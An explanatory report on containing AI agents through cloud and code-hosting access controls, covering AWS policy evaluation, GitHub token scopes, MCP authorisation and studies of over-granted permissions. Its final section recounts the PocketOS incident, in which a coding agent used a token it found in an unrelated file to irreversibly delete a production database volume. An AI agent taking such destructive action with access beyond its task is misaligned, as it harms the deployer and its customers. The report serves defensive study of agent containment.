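# Containing AI agents with third-party access control that may be misconfigured

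## What does it mean to contain an agent with someone else's access control?

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as editing files, running commands, sending messages and calling the programming interfaces of online services. The deployer is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does. Much of what agents work on, such as source code on GitHub or databases and servers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), is hosted by an outside company, the provider. The provider's platform decides whether to allow each request to use these resources. On a cloud platform, the part that makes these decisions is called identity and access management (IAM).

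Providers built these access controls for employees and ordinary software. Deployers now also use them to contain agents, that is, to keep an agent from doing anything the deployer did not intend. This does not always work. In 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company, using a token that granted more access than its owner knew.

Deployers have good reason to want a limit outside the model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model trained never to do something will comply only with some probability, which varies with the input and the context. If a model correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can search for the other 1%. A conventional access check produces the same result for the same request every time, however persuasive the text that led the agent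 to send it. AWS tells its customers to "assume an agent can do anything within its granted entitlements" and to design their controls accordingly. Under that assumption, containment depends entirely on the entitlements and the software that enforces them.

### From a tool call to a decision

Suppose a user asks an agent which files are in a storage bucket (a named container for files). The model uses a list of tool descriptions to produce a structured call, which contains a tool's name and arguments. The call has no effect outside the model until a host program picks it up, often through a tool server built to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. That software turns the call into a web request, attaches a credential and sends the request to the provider.

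The credential is a key, token or temporary session that proves an identity to the provider and gives its holder that identity's permissions. The identity may be a person's user account, in which case the agent acts as that person. It may also be a service account, made for a program, or a role, which is a set of permissions that a user or program takes on for a limited time by obtaining temporary credentials.

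The provider must then establish which identity sent the request (authentication) and whether that identity may do this particular thing (authorisation). Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, insist on keeping these checks separate because an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a given request. They also observe that the user who set the task, the model that chose the action, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may be four different parties.

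Providers specify what an identity may do in two main ways, policies and scopes. A policy is a document whose statements allow or deny operations on resources. A scope is the set of operations and resources for which a token is valid, and the owner usually picks it from a menu when creating the token. A scope can't add to the user's own access. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, a token can do only what both its scope and the user's access allow.

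The provider checks a request without seeing the user's instruction. It receives only an operation, a resource and a credential, so a request to delete a file looks the same whether the user wanted it or the agent misread the task. AWS now adds markers to requests from agents that connect through its own managed MCP servers, so that a policy can treat an agent's call differently from a developer's. The markers show the route a request took but not its purpose.

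### How AWS evaluates a request

AWS is a useful example because it publishes its rules in more detail than most providers. It first authenticates the sender of a request, although a few services, such as the storage service S3, accept some anonymous requests. It then gathers the details of the request: the identity that sent it, which AWS's *Processing the request context* calls the principal, the action, the resource, and circumstances such as the time, the network address and any labels on the identity. AWS compares all of this with the policies. If a policy lets identities labelled with department 123 create one named bucket, a request to delete that bucket does not match, and neither does a request to create it from an identity labelled with department 321 or one with no label.

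For a request that stays within one account, AWS (2025) sets out the following order.

1. AWS starts from refusal. A request that no policy allows meets what AWS calls an implicit deny. The exception is the account's root user, who has full access from the outset.
2. AWS searches every applicable policy, of whatever type, for a statement that denies the request. One such explicit deny is final, whatever the other policies allow.
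3. Organisation policies come next. A company with many AWS accounts can set resource control policies, which cap what anyone may do to the resources in an account, and service control policies, which cap what the account's own users and roles may do. Where these exist, each type must allow the request.
4. AWS reads any policy on the resource itself, such as a bucket. For most resources an allow here or in step 5 is enough. Encryption keys are stricter, and so are the policies that control who may take on a role: in both cases the resource's own policy must contain the allow.
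5. AWS reads the identity-based policies, the ones on the user or role. If the request still has no allow, AWS refuses it.
6. If the user or role has a permissions boundary, an optional ceiling, the boundary must allow the request too.
7. If the credential is a temporary session and the program that requested it passed a session policy, that policy must also allow the request.

The types combine in different ways. In AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, policies on the identity and on the resource add up, while boundaries and organisation policies only cut down. For a role session within one account, the permissions that remain come out as

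*G* = (((*I* ∩ *B* ∩ *S*) ∪ *R*) ∩ *O*) \ *D*

where *I* is what the identity-based policies allow, *B* the permissions boundary, *S* the session policy, *O* the organisation policies and *D* everything that any policy explicitly denies. A boundary, session policy or organisation policy that does not exist removes nothing. *R* is what resource policies grant directly to the session.

Grants in *R* can fall outside the ceilings *B* and *S*, depending on whom the policy names. If a bucket's policy names the role, the boundary and the session policy still limit the grant. If it names the individual session, they do not, unless one of them contains an explicit deny. Likewise, if the policy names an individual IAM user, that user's boundary limits the grant only where it contains an explicit deny. In an example from AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, a user called Nikhil has a boundary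 that allows a handful of services and explicitly denies access to the log bucket. The boundary does not list the service that stores passwords and keys. If somebody adds a policy to the log bucket that lets Nikhil write there, AWS still refuses him. But if somebody adds a policy to a stored secret that lets him read it, he can, because the boundary omits secrets without explicitly denying access to them. A deployer who wants to be sure that an agent never does something should therefore explicitly deny it rather than leave it off a list of permissions.

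Organisation policies also have gaps. Service control policies do not apply to identities in the organisation's management account, or to the special roles that AWS services use for their own work. Resource control policies always come with a built-in allow for everything, which nobody can detach, so in practice they restrict access only through explicit denies.

A policy statement itself can be very short. This one lets an agent read the files in a single bucket:

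```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::team-reports/*"
}
```

The asterisk is a wildcard for any text, so the last line covers every file in the bucket. Changing the action to `s3:*` would let the agent overwrite and delete the files as well as read them, because the names of those operations also begin with `s3:`. Any file operation that Amazon later adds to the service will match too. Changing the resource to `*` as well would extend the statement to every bucket in the account and to operations on the buckets themselves, such as deleting them or rewriting the policies that control who else has access. The new statement is shorter than the original, and nothing in the agent's ordinary work would reveal the difference, since it can read reports either way.

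The same wildcards are harmless in a permissions boundary, which limits what a user's policies can allow but grants nothing itself. In an example from AWS's documentation, a user named Shirley has a boundary that lists `s3:*` and two similar entries, on all resources, and a single policy that allows creating users. She can't do anything, because the one permission in her policy falls outside the boundary.

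### Intended, granted and effective authority

To judge whether an agent is contained, it helps to treat each permission as an operation paired with the resource it acts on. "Read issues in repository A" and "read issues in repository B" are then separate permissions. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) use this representation in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. It makes an agent's authority a set that one can count and compare.

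Intended authority is the set of pairs that the deployer means the agent to have. Granted authority is the set that the written policies and scopes allow, which for an AWS role session is *G* in the formula above. Effective authority is the set of pairs that the agent can in fact bring about. Parkinson and colleagues define it as everything the agent can cause the deployment to perform, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. Containment is then a simple condition:

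effective authority ⊆ intended authority

Whether an agent is contained depends on its effective authority, meaning everything it can actually bring about, which can be larger than the granted authority a deployer reads in the policy documents. Parkinson and colleagues list several sources of this extra authority, including credentials inside tools, tokens kept by tool servers, and confused deputies, which are more privileged programs that the agent can induce to act for it. The granted permissions can also give an agent a way to bypass its own restrictions. In an example from AWS's documentation, an employee called Zhang has a boundary that rules out every S3 operation, but he can create new users with S3 access, so his effective authority includes many operations that he was never granted. AWS comments that the administrator who set this up has in effect trusted Zhang with S3.

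The effective set can also be smaller than the granted set, when another layer blocks some of what the provider would allow. Containment can therefore hold even if the policy is too permissive, but it then depends on that other layer.

Intended authority is the hardest of the three to define. A conventional app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can work out in advance what it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write in the comment box. The right permissions depend on the task, but policies and tokens usually exist well before the task is known. A deployer who writes one policy for all the agent's tasks has to include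 every permission that any of them might need, even though each task needs only a small part of them.

Counting pairs also misses harm that comes from combining them. An agent that may read private code and post in public can publish the private code, even if the deployer intended each permission separately. Parkinson and colleagues address this by forbidding certain properties from occurring together in one session, whatever the individual grants allow. The subset condition is therefore necessary for containment but not sufficient.

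### One token and thirty repositories

Parkinson and colleagues give a typical example. A developer connects a coding assistant to GitHub through GitHub's own MCP server and asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository. The assistant needs two read-only tools, one that lists issues and one that reads an issue.

The developer has to give the server a credential, and the quickest choice is a classic personal access token with the `repo` scope. This scope gives full read and write access to public and private repositories, including their code, collaborators and webhooks (automatic notifications to other systems). The developer cannot limit the token to chosen repositories. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, it gives access to all the user's personal repositories and every repository in the organisations to which the user has access. In its documentation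 for a June release of the server, GitHub (2026) lists 41 tools that an agent receives by default. Of these, 16 can write, with actions such as creating and deleting files, pushing code, and opening and merging pull requests. Two of the reading tools need a further scope, so an agent with this token can use about 40.

Suppose the developer can access 30 repositories.

| | Tools | Repositories | Pairs |
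|---|---|---|---|
| What the task needs | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| What the classic token allows through the server | 40 | 30 | 1,200 |
| Of these, pairs that can write | 16 | 30 | 480 |

The task needs one pair in 600. The total is approximate because a few tools, such as the one that searches for users, do not belong to any single repository. It also excludes what the token could do without the server, such as adding collaborators, for which the server offers no tool by default. The token cannot delete a whole repository, which requires a separate scope. When the developer joins a thirty-first repository, the token gains some 40 pairs without any change to its settings.

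GitHub's fine-grained tokens are a better option. A token can be limited to reading issues in one repository, which keeps the granted authority close to the two pairs the task needs, though every such token can also read all public repositories. But if the developer next wants the assistant to fix a failing build, the token is too narrow, and the developer must create another one or use something broader.

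The developer might instead keep the classic token and start the server in read-only mode, which withholds the 16 writing tools. This is a much weaker limit, because the token's permissions don't change. GitHub's instructions suggest keeping the token in an environment variable or a configuration file, and a coding assistant that can run commands on the same machine may well be able to read either. It can then use the token to call GitHub directly, and GitHub will allow the write. The granted authority is still about 1,200 pairs, and whether the effective authority is any smaller depends on how well the developer has hidden the token.

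GitHub's server uses both approaches, depending on the type of token. Since January, it has checked a classic token's scopes at startup and hidden the tools that the token cannot use (GitHub, 2026). With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool, and GitHub's API refuses requests that the token does not permit. The server therefore shows the longer list of tools with the narrower credential, although that list may look more alarming.

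### Three ways for the boundary to fail

An agent's effective authority can exceed what its deployer intended for three reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The deployer may grant too much access, such as a classic GitHub token when a fine-grained one would do, or `s3:*` when `s3:GetObject` would do. The deployer may also leave a stray credential, a key meant for some other purpose, where the agent can find it. This counts as granting too much even if the agent's own policy is flawless, because somebody gave the key its permissions and the deployer made it available to the agent.

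The provider's scopes or defaults may be too broad. The deployer may want to grant less access but find no narrower option, or may accept the defaults without looking at the options. According to GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps*, a user who connects an app through OAuth, the standard method for letting an app act on one's behalf, cannot limit it to read-only access to source code. An app that only needs to read private code must also be given permission to change it. Fine-grained tokens avoid this problem, but they cannot cover several organisations at once or contribute to a public project of which the user is not a member. A deployer whose agent does such work has to go back to the broader classic token. It can then be hard to say whether the provider or the deployer is at fault. A workable test is whether the provider offered a narrower grant that would still have covered the work. If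 it did, the deployer is responsible for the excess access.

Finally, the provider may fail to enforce the policy. The provider offers the means to express a narrow policy and the deployer has written one, but a fault in the provider's software lets a forbidden request through. Effective authority then exceeds intended authority, even though granted authority lies within it. This is the only one of the three that a deployer cannot find by reading policies, because the policies are correct.

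Providers' terms assign some of this responsibility in advance. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for the infrastructure and customers responsible for using the IAM tools to apply the appropriate permissions. AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* applies the same division to AWS's platform for running agents. Customers must therefore correct overly permissive policies, while the provider must fix flaws in enforcement. If the narrowest scope the provider offers is still too broad, only the provider can change it, but the customer bears the loss until it does.

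## How often do cloud permissions exceed what the work needs?

Under AWS's terms, customers are responsible for correcting policies that grant too much. To measure how often they fail to do so, researchers have to compare what a policy grants with what the work needs, which few organisations write down. Researchers have therefore estimated the need in two ways. Some read a program's code to work out which permissions its calls require. Others use activity records to count the permissions that people and programs have used. Both methods show a great deal of excess, but the published figures range from 18% to 99% because they are percentages of different things.

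### A sample of 789 applications

Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) analyzed application code in *Overprivilege Analysis of Security Policies in Serverless Cloud Applications*. A serverless application consists of small functions that run on the provider's machines when triggered by an event, such as a web request. In AWS's version, Lambda, each function acts under a role. Many developers deploy these applications with the Serverless Framework, a tool that lets them declare permissions in a configuration file next to the code. A researcher can then read which permissions the functions are granted and which they need, without access to anybody's cloud account.

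In October 2025 Yeboah-Duako and Datta searched GitHub for repositories tagged "serverless" and found 167,290. They kept the 5,227 that had at least ten stars (a user's mark of interest) and dated from 2014 or later. Of these, 1,273 contained a Serverless Framework configuration file. Those repositories held 3,714 applications, of which the software could parse 3,363. AWS hosted 2,553 of those, and 2,244 of the AWS applications used a language that the analysis covers (JavaScript or TypeScript, Python, Go). Only 886 defined an IAM policy for at least one function. The analysis failed on 97, leaving 789 applications with 1,293 functions.

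The results therefore describe moderately popular public code, written for one provider with one tool. Some of it is teaching material. Of the five applications the study examines in detail, one is a starter template and another is a Twitter clone. It is unclear how many of the 789 run in production. The study does not include companies' private code, where a security team may have reviewed the policies.

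### How PrivLess infers what a function needs

PrivLess, a program built by Yeboah-Duako and Datta, starts from a table that links each operation in AWS's programming library to the permission it requires. AWS documents these links in scattered places, so PrivLess gathers candidate permissions in several ways and scores them. A permission gets three points if it appears in AWS's official list, three if it appears in the library's annotations, two if it follows from the operation's name, one if the documentation's prose mentions it, and one if it matches a hand-written rule. PrivLess picks the candidate with the most points and treats four points as high confidence.

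PrivLess then traces the code of each function, including any modules it calls, and lists every request to an AWS service. The arguments of a request can change the answer. Reading a file from S3 takes `s3:GetObject`, but asking for a particular version of the file takes `s3:GetObjectVersion`. Together these permissions form the required set *R*<sub>f</sub> for function *f*. If *G*<sub>f</sub> is the set that the developer granted, the excess is

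*G*<sub>f</sub> \ *R*<sub>f</sub>

Reading code without running it produces some errors, so PrivLess adjusts its list of required permissions before counting the excess. It drops any permission the developer never granted, on the assumption that the application works as published. It also adds back some granted permissions for which it found no call, which lowers the estimate of excess. It adds one back only if the permission belongs to a service the function uses, no other function in the application visibly needs it, and it does not give write access to a function that otherwise only reads.

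PrivLess can still count needed permissions as excess. In two of the detailed cases, it discards a pair of permissions for sending traces to X-Ray, AWS's tool for following requests through an application, because no application code calls X-Ray. But when a developer switches tracing on, Lambda sends the traces itself under the function's role, so those functions may well need both permissions.

### Six permissions where one would do

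One application in the study manages a list of tasks. Each of its five functions needs only one operation on a table in DynamoDB, AWS's database service, but they share a policy that allows six: `Query`, `Scan`, `GetItem`, `PutItem`, `UpdateItem` and `DeleteItem`.

| Function | Permission it needs | Permissions it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Create | `PutItem` | 6 |
| List | `Scan` | 6 |
| Get | `GetItem` | 6 |
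| Update | `UpdateItem` | 6 |
| Delete | `DeleteItem` | 6 |
| Total | 5 grants | 30 grants |

Only 5 of the 30 grants are needed, so the possible reduction is 1 − 5/30 = 83.3%. No function uses `Query`, but deleting it from the shared policy would remove only 5 of the 25 unneeded grants. The other 20 exist because the functions share a policy. They are still dangerous, because an attacker who took over the list function, for example through a malicious software library, could delete every task in the table.

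Yeboah-Duako and Datta's count is inconsistent for a photo-management application. Its single policy gives 29 permissions to each of 18 functions, which makes 522 grants. PrivLess identifies 22 of the 29 permissions as needed, and the reported reduction of 95.8% compares the 522 grants with those 22 permissions. But the policy that PrivLess proposes still gives all 22 permissions to all 18 functions, which makes 396 grants, a reduction of 24%.

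### Half the applications, and a few enormous policies

PrivLess found unneeded permissions in 376 of the 789 applications, or 47.7%. The median application holds 9 permissions and needs 1. Yeboah-Duako and Datta report two different pairs of means, and in both the number granted is more than 250 times the number required. Their introduction gives 418.75 permissions granted and 1.55 required, while their results give 683.37 and 2.40 per application, from totals of 538,390 and 1,896. Dividing those totals by the number of functions gives about 416 and 1.5, so the introduction's figures may be averages per function from a slightly different run.

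A minority of policies produces these means.

| Policy | Applications | Average permissions granted | Share with excess | Share of all grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildcard among the operations | 184 | 2,877.62 | 59.2% | about 98% |
| No such wildcard | 605 | 14.72 | 44.1% | about 2% |

Wildcards account for 98% of the permissions granted to one code-sharing site in the sample. Its 10 functions share a policy that names six database operations and adds two wildcards. PrivLess expands the first, `s3:*`, to 229 operations, and the second, for an image-recognition service, adds 76. Each function therefore holds 311 permissions and the application 3,110, though it needs only about eight different ones. Ten applications in the sample allow every operation on every AWS service.

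Hardly any applications are therefore close to the average of several hundred permissions. When one of the 605 applications without wildcards has excess permissions, it typically has only a few unneeded operations. Yeboah-Duako and Datta estimate that 61.78% of the permissions granted to these 605 could be removed. About half of all the applications show no excess.

The half with no excess is probably too large, because PrivLess counts operations and ignores which resources they apply to. A function that needs to read one bucket but may read them all shows no excess if `s3:GetObject` is the only operation in its policy. The policies of 630 applications (79.8%) have a wildcard among their resources, and 354 allow at least one operation on any resource. Some AWS operations cannot be limited to particular resources, but file reads can. Another 19 applications rely on default roles that PrivLess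 cannot inspect, so the permissions from those roles are not counted. About 75 applications with a wildcard among their operations are also counted as having no excess. Most of these must have a wildcard for an entire service, and few functions can need every operation that a service offers.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta put the ratio of granted to needed permissions at 3.60 for applications with a separate policy for each function and 95.94 for those with one global policy. Splitting the policy may not explain the whole difference, since developers who do so probably also avoid wildcards. Only 52 applications have just function-specific policies, while 699 have just a global policy. The 19 applications that combine the two kinds average 1,089 permissions, more than either group.

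The study also uses keywords in permission names to sort permissions by what an attacker could do with them. It reports that 18.8% of applications have unneeded permissions for privilege escalation, which means using existing access to gain more, for example by taking on a stronger role. However, the count behind this figure is 93 of 789 applications, or 11.8%, and 19 applications do need such permissions. The true share is probably closer to a tenth than a fifth. Twelve applications have permissions that could be used to hide an attack, such as permission to stop the audit log or delete alarms, and none of the twelve needs them.

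### What the usage studies count

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), a joint project with the security company Cyera, covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business software such as customer databases. The workers used 4% of the permissions over 90 days. The report defines a permission as an operation on a type of resource. Oso explains that somebody who may read 500 sales records and opens one has used 100% of that permission. The 4% figure therefore overstates how much of their access the workers used.

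Much of the unused access, however, belongs to people who do not use the application. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that in most applications only 4 workers in 100 do anything over 90 days, and that these active workers use 17% of their permissions. If only 4% of all permissions are used, then roughly three quarters must belong to inactive workers. These figures are consistent only if active workers each hold many more permissions than inactive ones, or if the two companies averaged in a way they do not explain. The 96% therefore reflects idle accounts at least as much as roles that are too broad for active workers.

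Microsoft published figures on how permissions are used on cloud platforms years before Oso's project, which Oso describes as the first to examine how permissions are exercised in production. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. Its *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, based on more than 500 risk assessments, found that identities used 1% of the permissions they were granted across AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Programs outnumbered people ten to one among these identities, and over 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in 90 days.

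More than half the identities in the 2023 data were what Microsoft calls super admins, with access to all permissions and all resources. The platforms had over 40,000 permissions, so an identity that held them all would have to use more than 400 to reach 1%. Such an identity will almost certainly use a low percentage of its permissions, whether or not its owner has a good reason to be an administrator. The percentage also falls as providers add features. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) counts 51,000 permissions, up 22% in a year, with 2% in use. An administrator with full access who did the same work in both years would have used a smaller share in the second.

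Tenable, another security company, found in its *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) that 18% of organisations have roles that AWS's AI services can take on and that carry critical or high excess permissions. These services include SageMaker, for building models, and Bedrock, for running models and agents. The AI findings draw on anonymised data from April to December 2025, but the report doesn't give the number of organisations. Many of the roles may have no agent using them at present, as Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) reports that 73% of SageMaker roles and 70% of Bedrock agent roles are inactive.

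| Study | Sample | Result | Unit of the percentage | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeboah-Duako and Datta | 789 public AWS applications | 47.7% have excess | Applications | University researchers |
| Oso and Cyera | 2.4 million workers | 4% used in 90 days | Permissions in business software | Sell permission controls for agents and data security |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Over 500 risk assessments | 1% used | Permissions on three clouds | Sold a tool for trimming permissions |
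| Tenable | Number of organisations not given | 18% have over-privileged roles open to AI services | Organisations | Sells cloud security software |

The companies in the table all sell a remedy for the problem they measure, and this affects which numbers they put in their headlines. The numbers can still be accurate, and only firms with access to customers' systems could have collected most of them. Their customers are also an unusual group, which could bias the results in either direction. Oso's chief executive, Graham Neray, points out in Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026) that the companies in its sample already invest in access and data security, and concludes that the average company almost certainly does worse. But an organisation that commissions a risk assessment may do so because it suspects a problem.

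### Why there is no single rate

A percentage of organisations can't be compared directly with a percentage of permissions or roles. Suppose each role has a 1% chance of being over-privileged, independently of the others. An organisation with 20 roles then has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of having at least one such role, and an organisation with 200 roles has an 87% chance. Tenable's 18% could therefore reflect a very low rate per role or a fairly high one, depending on how many roles the organisations have.

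Tenable has been inconsistent about what its 52% figure measures. Its own article gives it as the share of non-human identities, such as service accounts and roles, that have critical excess permissions. A Tenable manager quoted by Information Security Buzz gave it as the share of organisations that have at least one such identity, which is a much weaker claim.

The studies also define excessive permissions differently. PrivLess counts a permission as excessive if the code contains no matching call, while Oso and Microsoft count it as excessive if it goes unused. Neither definition is the same as exceeding intended authority, which none of these studies could observe. All of them also weight permissions equally, so the right to list a table counts as much as the right to delete it. The percentages are therefore of little use as estimates for a particular agent, but they do show that a deployer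 can't safely assume an existing role or employee account is narrow.

### Is an unused permission unneeded?

Cyera says a company can revoke access that no one uses "without anyone noticing", which assumes that unused access is unneeded. That assumption is usually right for an account that has been idle for months, but it is much less reliable for individual permissions of an active identity. Google's tool for trimming roles does not rely on it.

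That tool, the IAM recommender, compares the permissions an identity holds with those it used in the last 90 days. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, it then uses a machine-learning model to identify permissions that the identity has not used recently but will probably need. The model learns which permissions tend to go together from other customers' usage and from the roles that Google has written. Wang and Yadav (2019) explain in *Exploring the machine learning models behind Cloud IAM Recommender* that this step is needed because the 90 days may fall during someone's holiday or miss a scheduled job that rarely runs. Similarly, a company may go years without using the permission to restore a backup. An administrator has to review each of the recommender's suggestions before any permissions change.

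AWS records when an identity last used a service and keeps that data for at least 400 days, long enough to catch an annual job. But according to AWS's *GenerateServiceLastAccessedDetails*, the data include every attempt to call a service, so a refused request counts as use. They also do not show when an identity last used its permission to read or delete an individual file in S3, which the owner of an agent with `s3:*` would want to know.

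Conversely, an identity may not need every permission it has used. When an employee edits a virtual machine in Google's web console, the console displays the machine's current settings, and Google Cloud counts the permission to read them as used. It also counts permissions as used when a request only checks whether an identity holds them. An agent that tests what it can reach, or deletes something by mistake, leaves the same kind of record as one that does its job. Trimming its role to match that record would keep the permission that allowed the mistake.

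Code analysis avoids some of these problems, because a call that runs only once a year still appears in the code. But it works only where the code fixes the calls in advance. Reading an agent's host program would show which tools the agent has, but very little about which of them a given task requires.

### Why the excess stays

Writing a narrow policy takes knowledge that the person writing it often lacks. In an example from Wang and Yadav, an administrator doesn't know what her colleague Anita will be doing, so she gives Anita an editor role with more than two thousand permissions. Anita turns out to work with virtual machines every day and with stored files now and then. Dark Reading notes that developers who do know their own needs may still ask for everything they might ever use, to avoid having to ask again. Some of the excess in the serverless study fits this pattern. The photo application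 has seven image-recognition permissions that none of its functions use. A restaurant-ordering application gives all 11 of its functions full control of AWS's deployment service, although only the deployment process would use it. Those permissions account for 517 of the application's 570 grants.

Administrators also save effort by grouping people under a shared policy, which gives every member whatever permissions any other member needs. A separate policy for each user would remove this excess, but somebody would have to revise it each time a person changed teams. In *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning*, Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar (2022), who work for a security company, studied eight medium-sized companies, each with 13 to 150 users and 90 to 1,792 roles. They suggest tolerating a small fraction of unused permissions, for example 15%, because the policies are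 then easier to understand.

A policy that grants only what the work needs when it is written will soon grant more, because employees move, projects end and new services replace old ones while the grants remain. When AWS splits a broad permission into finer ones, a policy that uses the broad form keeps working, so nothing prompts its owner to adopt the narrower version. Providers can also add permissions to the roles they manage without the customer doing anything.

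The two kinds of error also have very different consequences for the person who makes them. Removing a permission that somebody needs stops work, often in production, and it is clear who caused it, whereas usually nothing happens if an unneeded permission is left in place. Shen, Shan and Zhou write in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* that when a legitimate user reports being denied access, the software's logs seldom show which permission was missing, so the administrator may grant too much to make the error go away.

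Even specialists are wary of changing a policy that works. Kazdagli and colleagues feared introducing errors into the companies' complex policies, so they left them unchanged and added a second set. A request then needed approval from both. Google Cloud customers who want to reduce permissions can create a custom role with only the permissions that the recommender suggests, but they must then maintain it themselves. They can instead choose a predefined role, which Google maintains, and accept some unused permissions, possibly many.

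To most companies, cleaning up excess permissions has not seemed worth the money. In Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, Neray writes that they kept broad roles and accepted an occasional breach instead. This approach relied on employees having neither the time nor the inclination to use most of their access.

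## Why do access tokens reach further than their owners intend?

An employee may never use most of the access her role gives her. But if she creates a token with the same access and saves it in a file, any program that can read the file can use all of that access, because providers normally accept a token from whoever presents it. She can restrict what such a program could do by setting limits on the token, but only limits that the provider offers.

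### Limits by place, operation and lifetime

Providers mainly limit tokens by place, operation and lifetime. A token may work only in certain accounts, projects or repositories. It may be able to read but not write, or manage issues but not code. It may expire after an hour or a year. A token can be restricted in one of these ways and unrestricted in another, so one that expires in an hour may still be able to empty an account before then.

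GitHub's fine-grained tokens improve on its classic ones mainly by limiting which repositories a token can reach and what it can do there, with separate read and write settings for issues, code, workflows and other features. The limits on lifetime are looser. A fine-grained token can last forever unless the organisation sets a maximum, and GitHub recommends but does not require an expiry date for classic tokens. GitHub deletes tokens that nobody has used for a year, but a forgotten script that runs every week will prevent its token from being deleted.

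The narrower tokens also have practical drawbacks that push people back to the broad ones. When GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens, it planned to lift the limits on using them across organisations and in outside projects, but both limits remain. Fine-grained tokens do not yet work for outside collaborators or give access to software packages. A user can create at most 50 of them, which is awkward for a deployer who wants a separate token for each of an agent's tasks.

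With OAuth, an app requests scopes, the provider shows the user a consent screen, and the app receives a token for what the user approves. The token can't be narrower than the scopes the provider offers. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) report in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* that Travis CI and CircleCI, two services that test code automatically, requested read-only access to code from the hosting sites Bitbucket and GitLab but had to request the much broader `repo` scope on GitHub. The services did the same job on all three sites, so the extra access came from the scopes GitHub offered.

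The current version of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (28 July 2026) sets rules to keep OAuth tokens narrow. The client, the program that connects the agent to a server, first sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and should list the scopes the request needs, and the client should request only those. If the server lists none, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only what basic functions need, but the server's developer decides what goes on it. When a later request needs more scopes, the client should obtain a new token with both the old and new ones, so that earlier operations keep working. The token therefore tends to widen during a session.

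The protocol also ties each token to one server. The client must state which server it wants the token for, and a server must reject any token issued for another. A malicious server therefore can't use the tokens it receives to access other servers that follow these rules.

None of this helps much with an agent on a developer's own machine. Authorisation is optional in the protocol, and the rules cover only servers that communicate over HTTP. A server that runs locally and exchanges text directly with the agent's host program should instead take its credentials from the environment, as was already the case in the previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025). The server then uses whatever token the developer has put there, however broad.

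Other providers are adding limits piecemeal. In July, the messaging company Twilio extended per-operation limits to another of its products, so that a key can read conversations without being able to delete users (*Restricted API Keys, Conversations (classic) permissions*, 2026). Since June, customers of the content-management company Sanity have been able to set an expiry date for tokens in its web console, but tokens still don't expire by default (*Set API token expiration in Manage*, 2026). Shopify will require all public apps on its shopping platform to use expiring tokens from January 2027 (*Action required*, 2026).

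### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its production database on Railway, a cloud hosting platform. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026), PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes what happened on the afternoon of Friday 24 April. A report in the AI Incident Database gives the date as Friday 25 April, but the 25th was a Saturday, and Crane wrote that day about the day before.

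The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk storage attached to a service. It needed a Railway token to do that, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains through Railway's command-line tool.

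The agent then sent Railway's API a single `volumeDelete` request with the identifier of the volume that held the production database. Railway validated the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

Afterwards Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what led to the action. However, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, prints the same command, so the request itself is not in dispute.

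If someone had deleted the volume in Railway's web dashboard, PocketOS would have had 48 hours to undo it. Abdelwahab confirms that the API deleted it immediately, with no undo. Eleven days earlier, according to antjanlaban (2026) in *Postgress volume lost*, another customer with two conflicting volumes had deleted the wrong one through the API and lost production data. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API's documentation described the deletion as permanent. The post does not mention an agent, and a tired engineer could easily make the same mistake.

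The backups seemed to be gone too. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the newest copy Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

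The data was in fact recoverable. Abdelwahab explains that the API call had also deleted the backups' entries, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps its own off-site copies for disasters, whether or not a customer sets up backups. Abdelwahab does not say which copy the company used. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a 27 April message in which Crane says Railway's chief executive told him the data was back.

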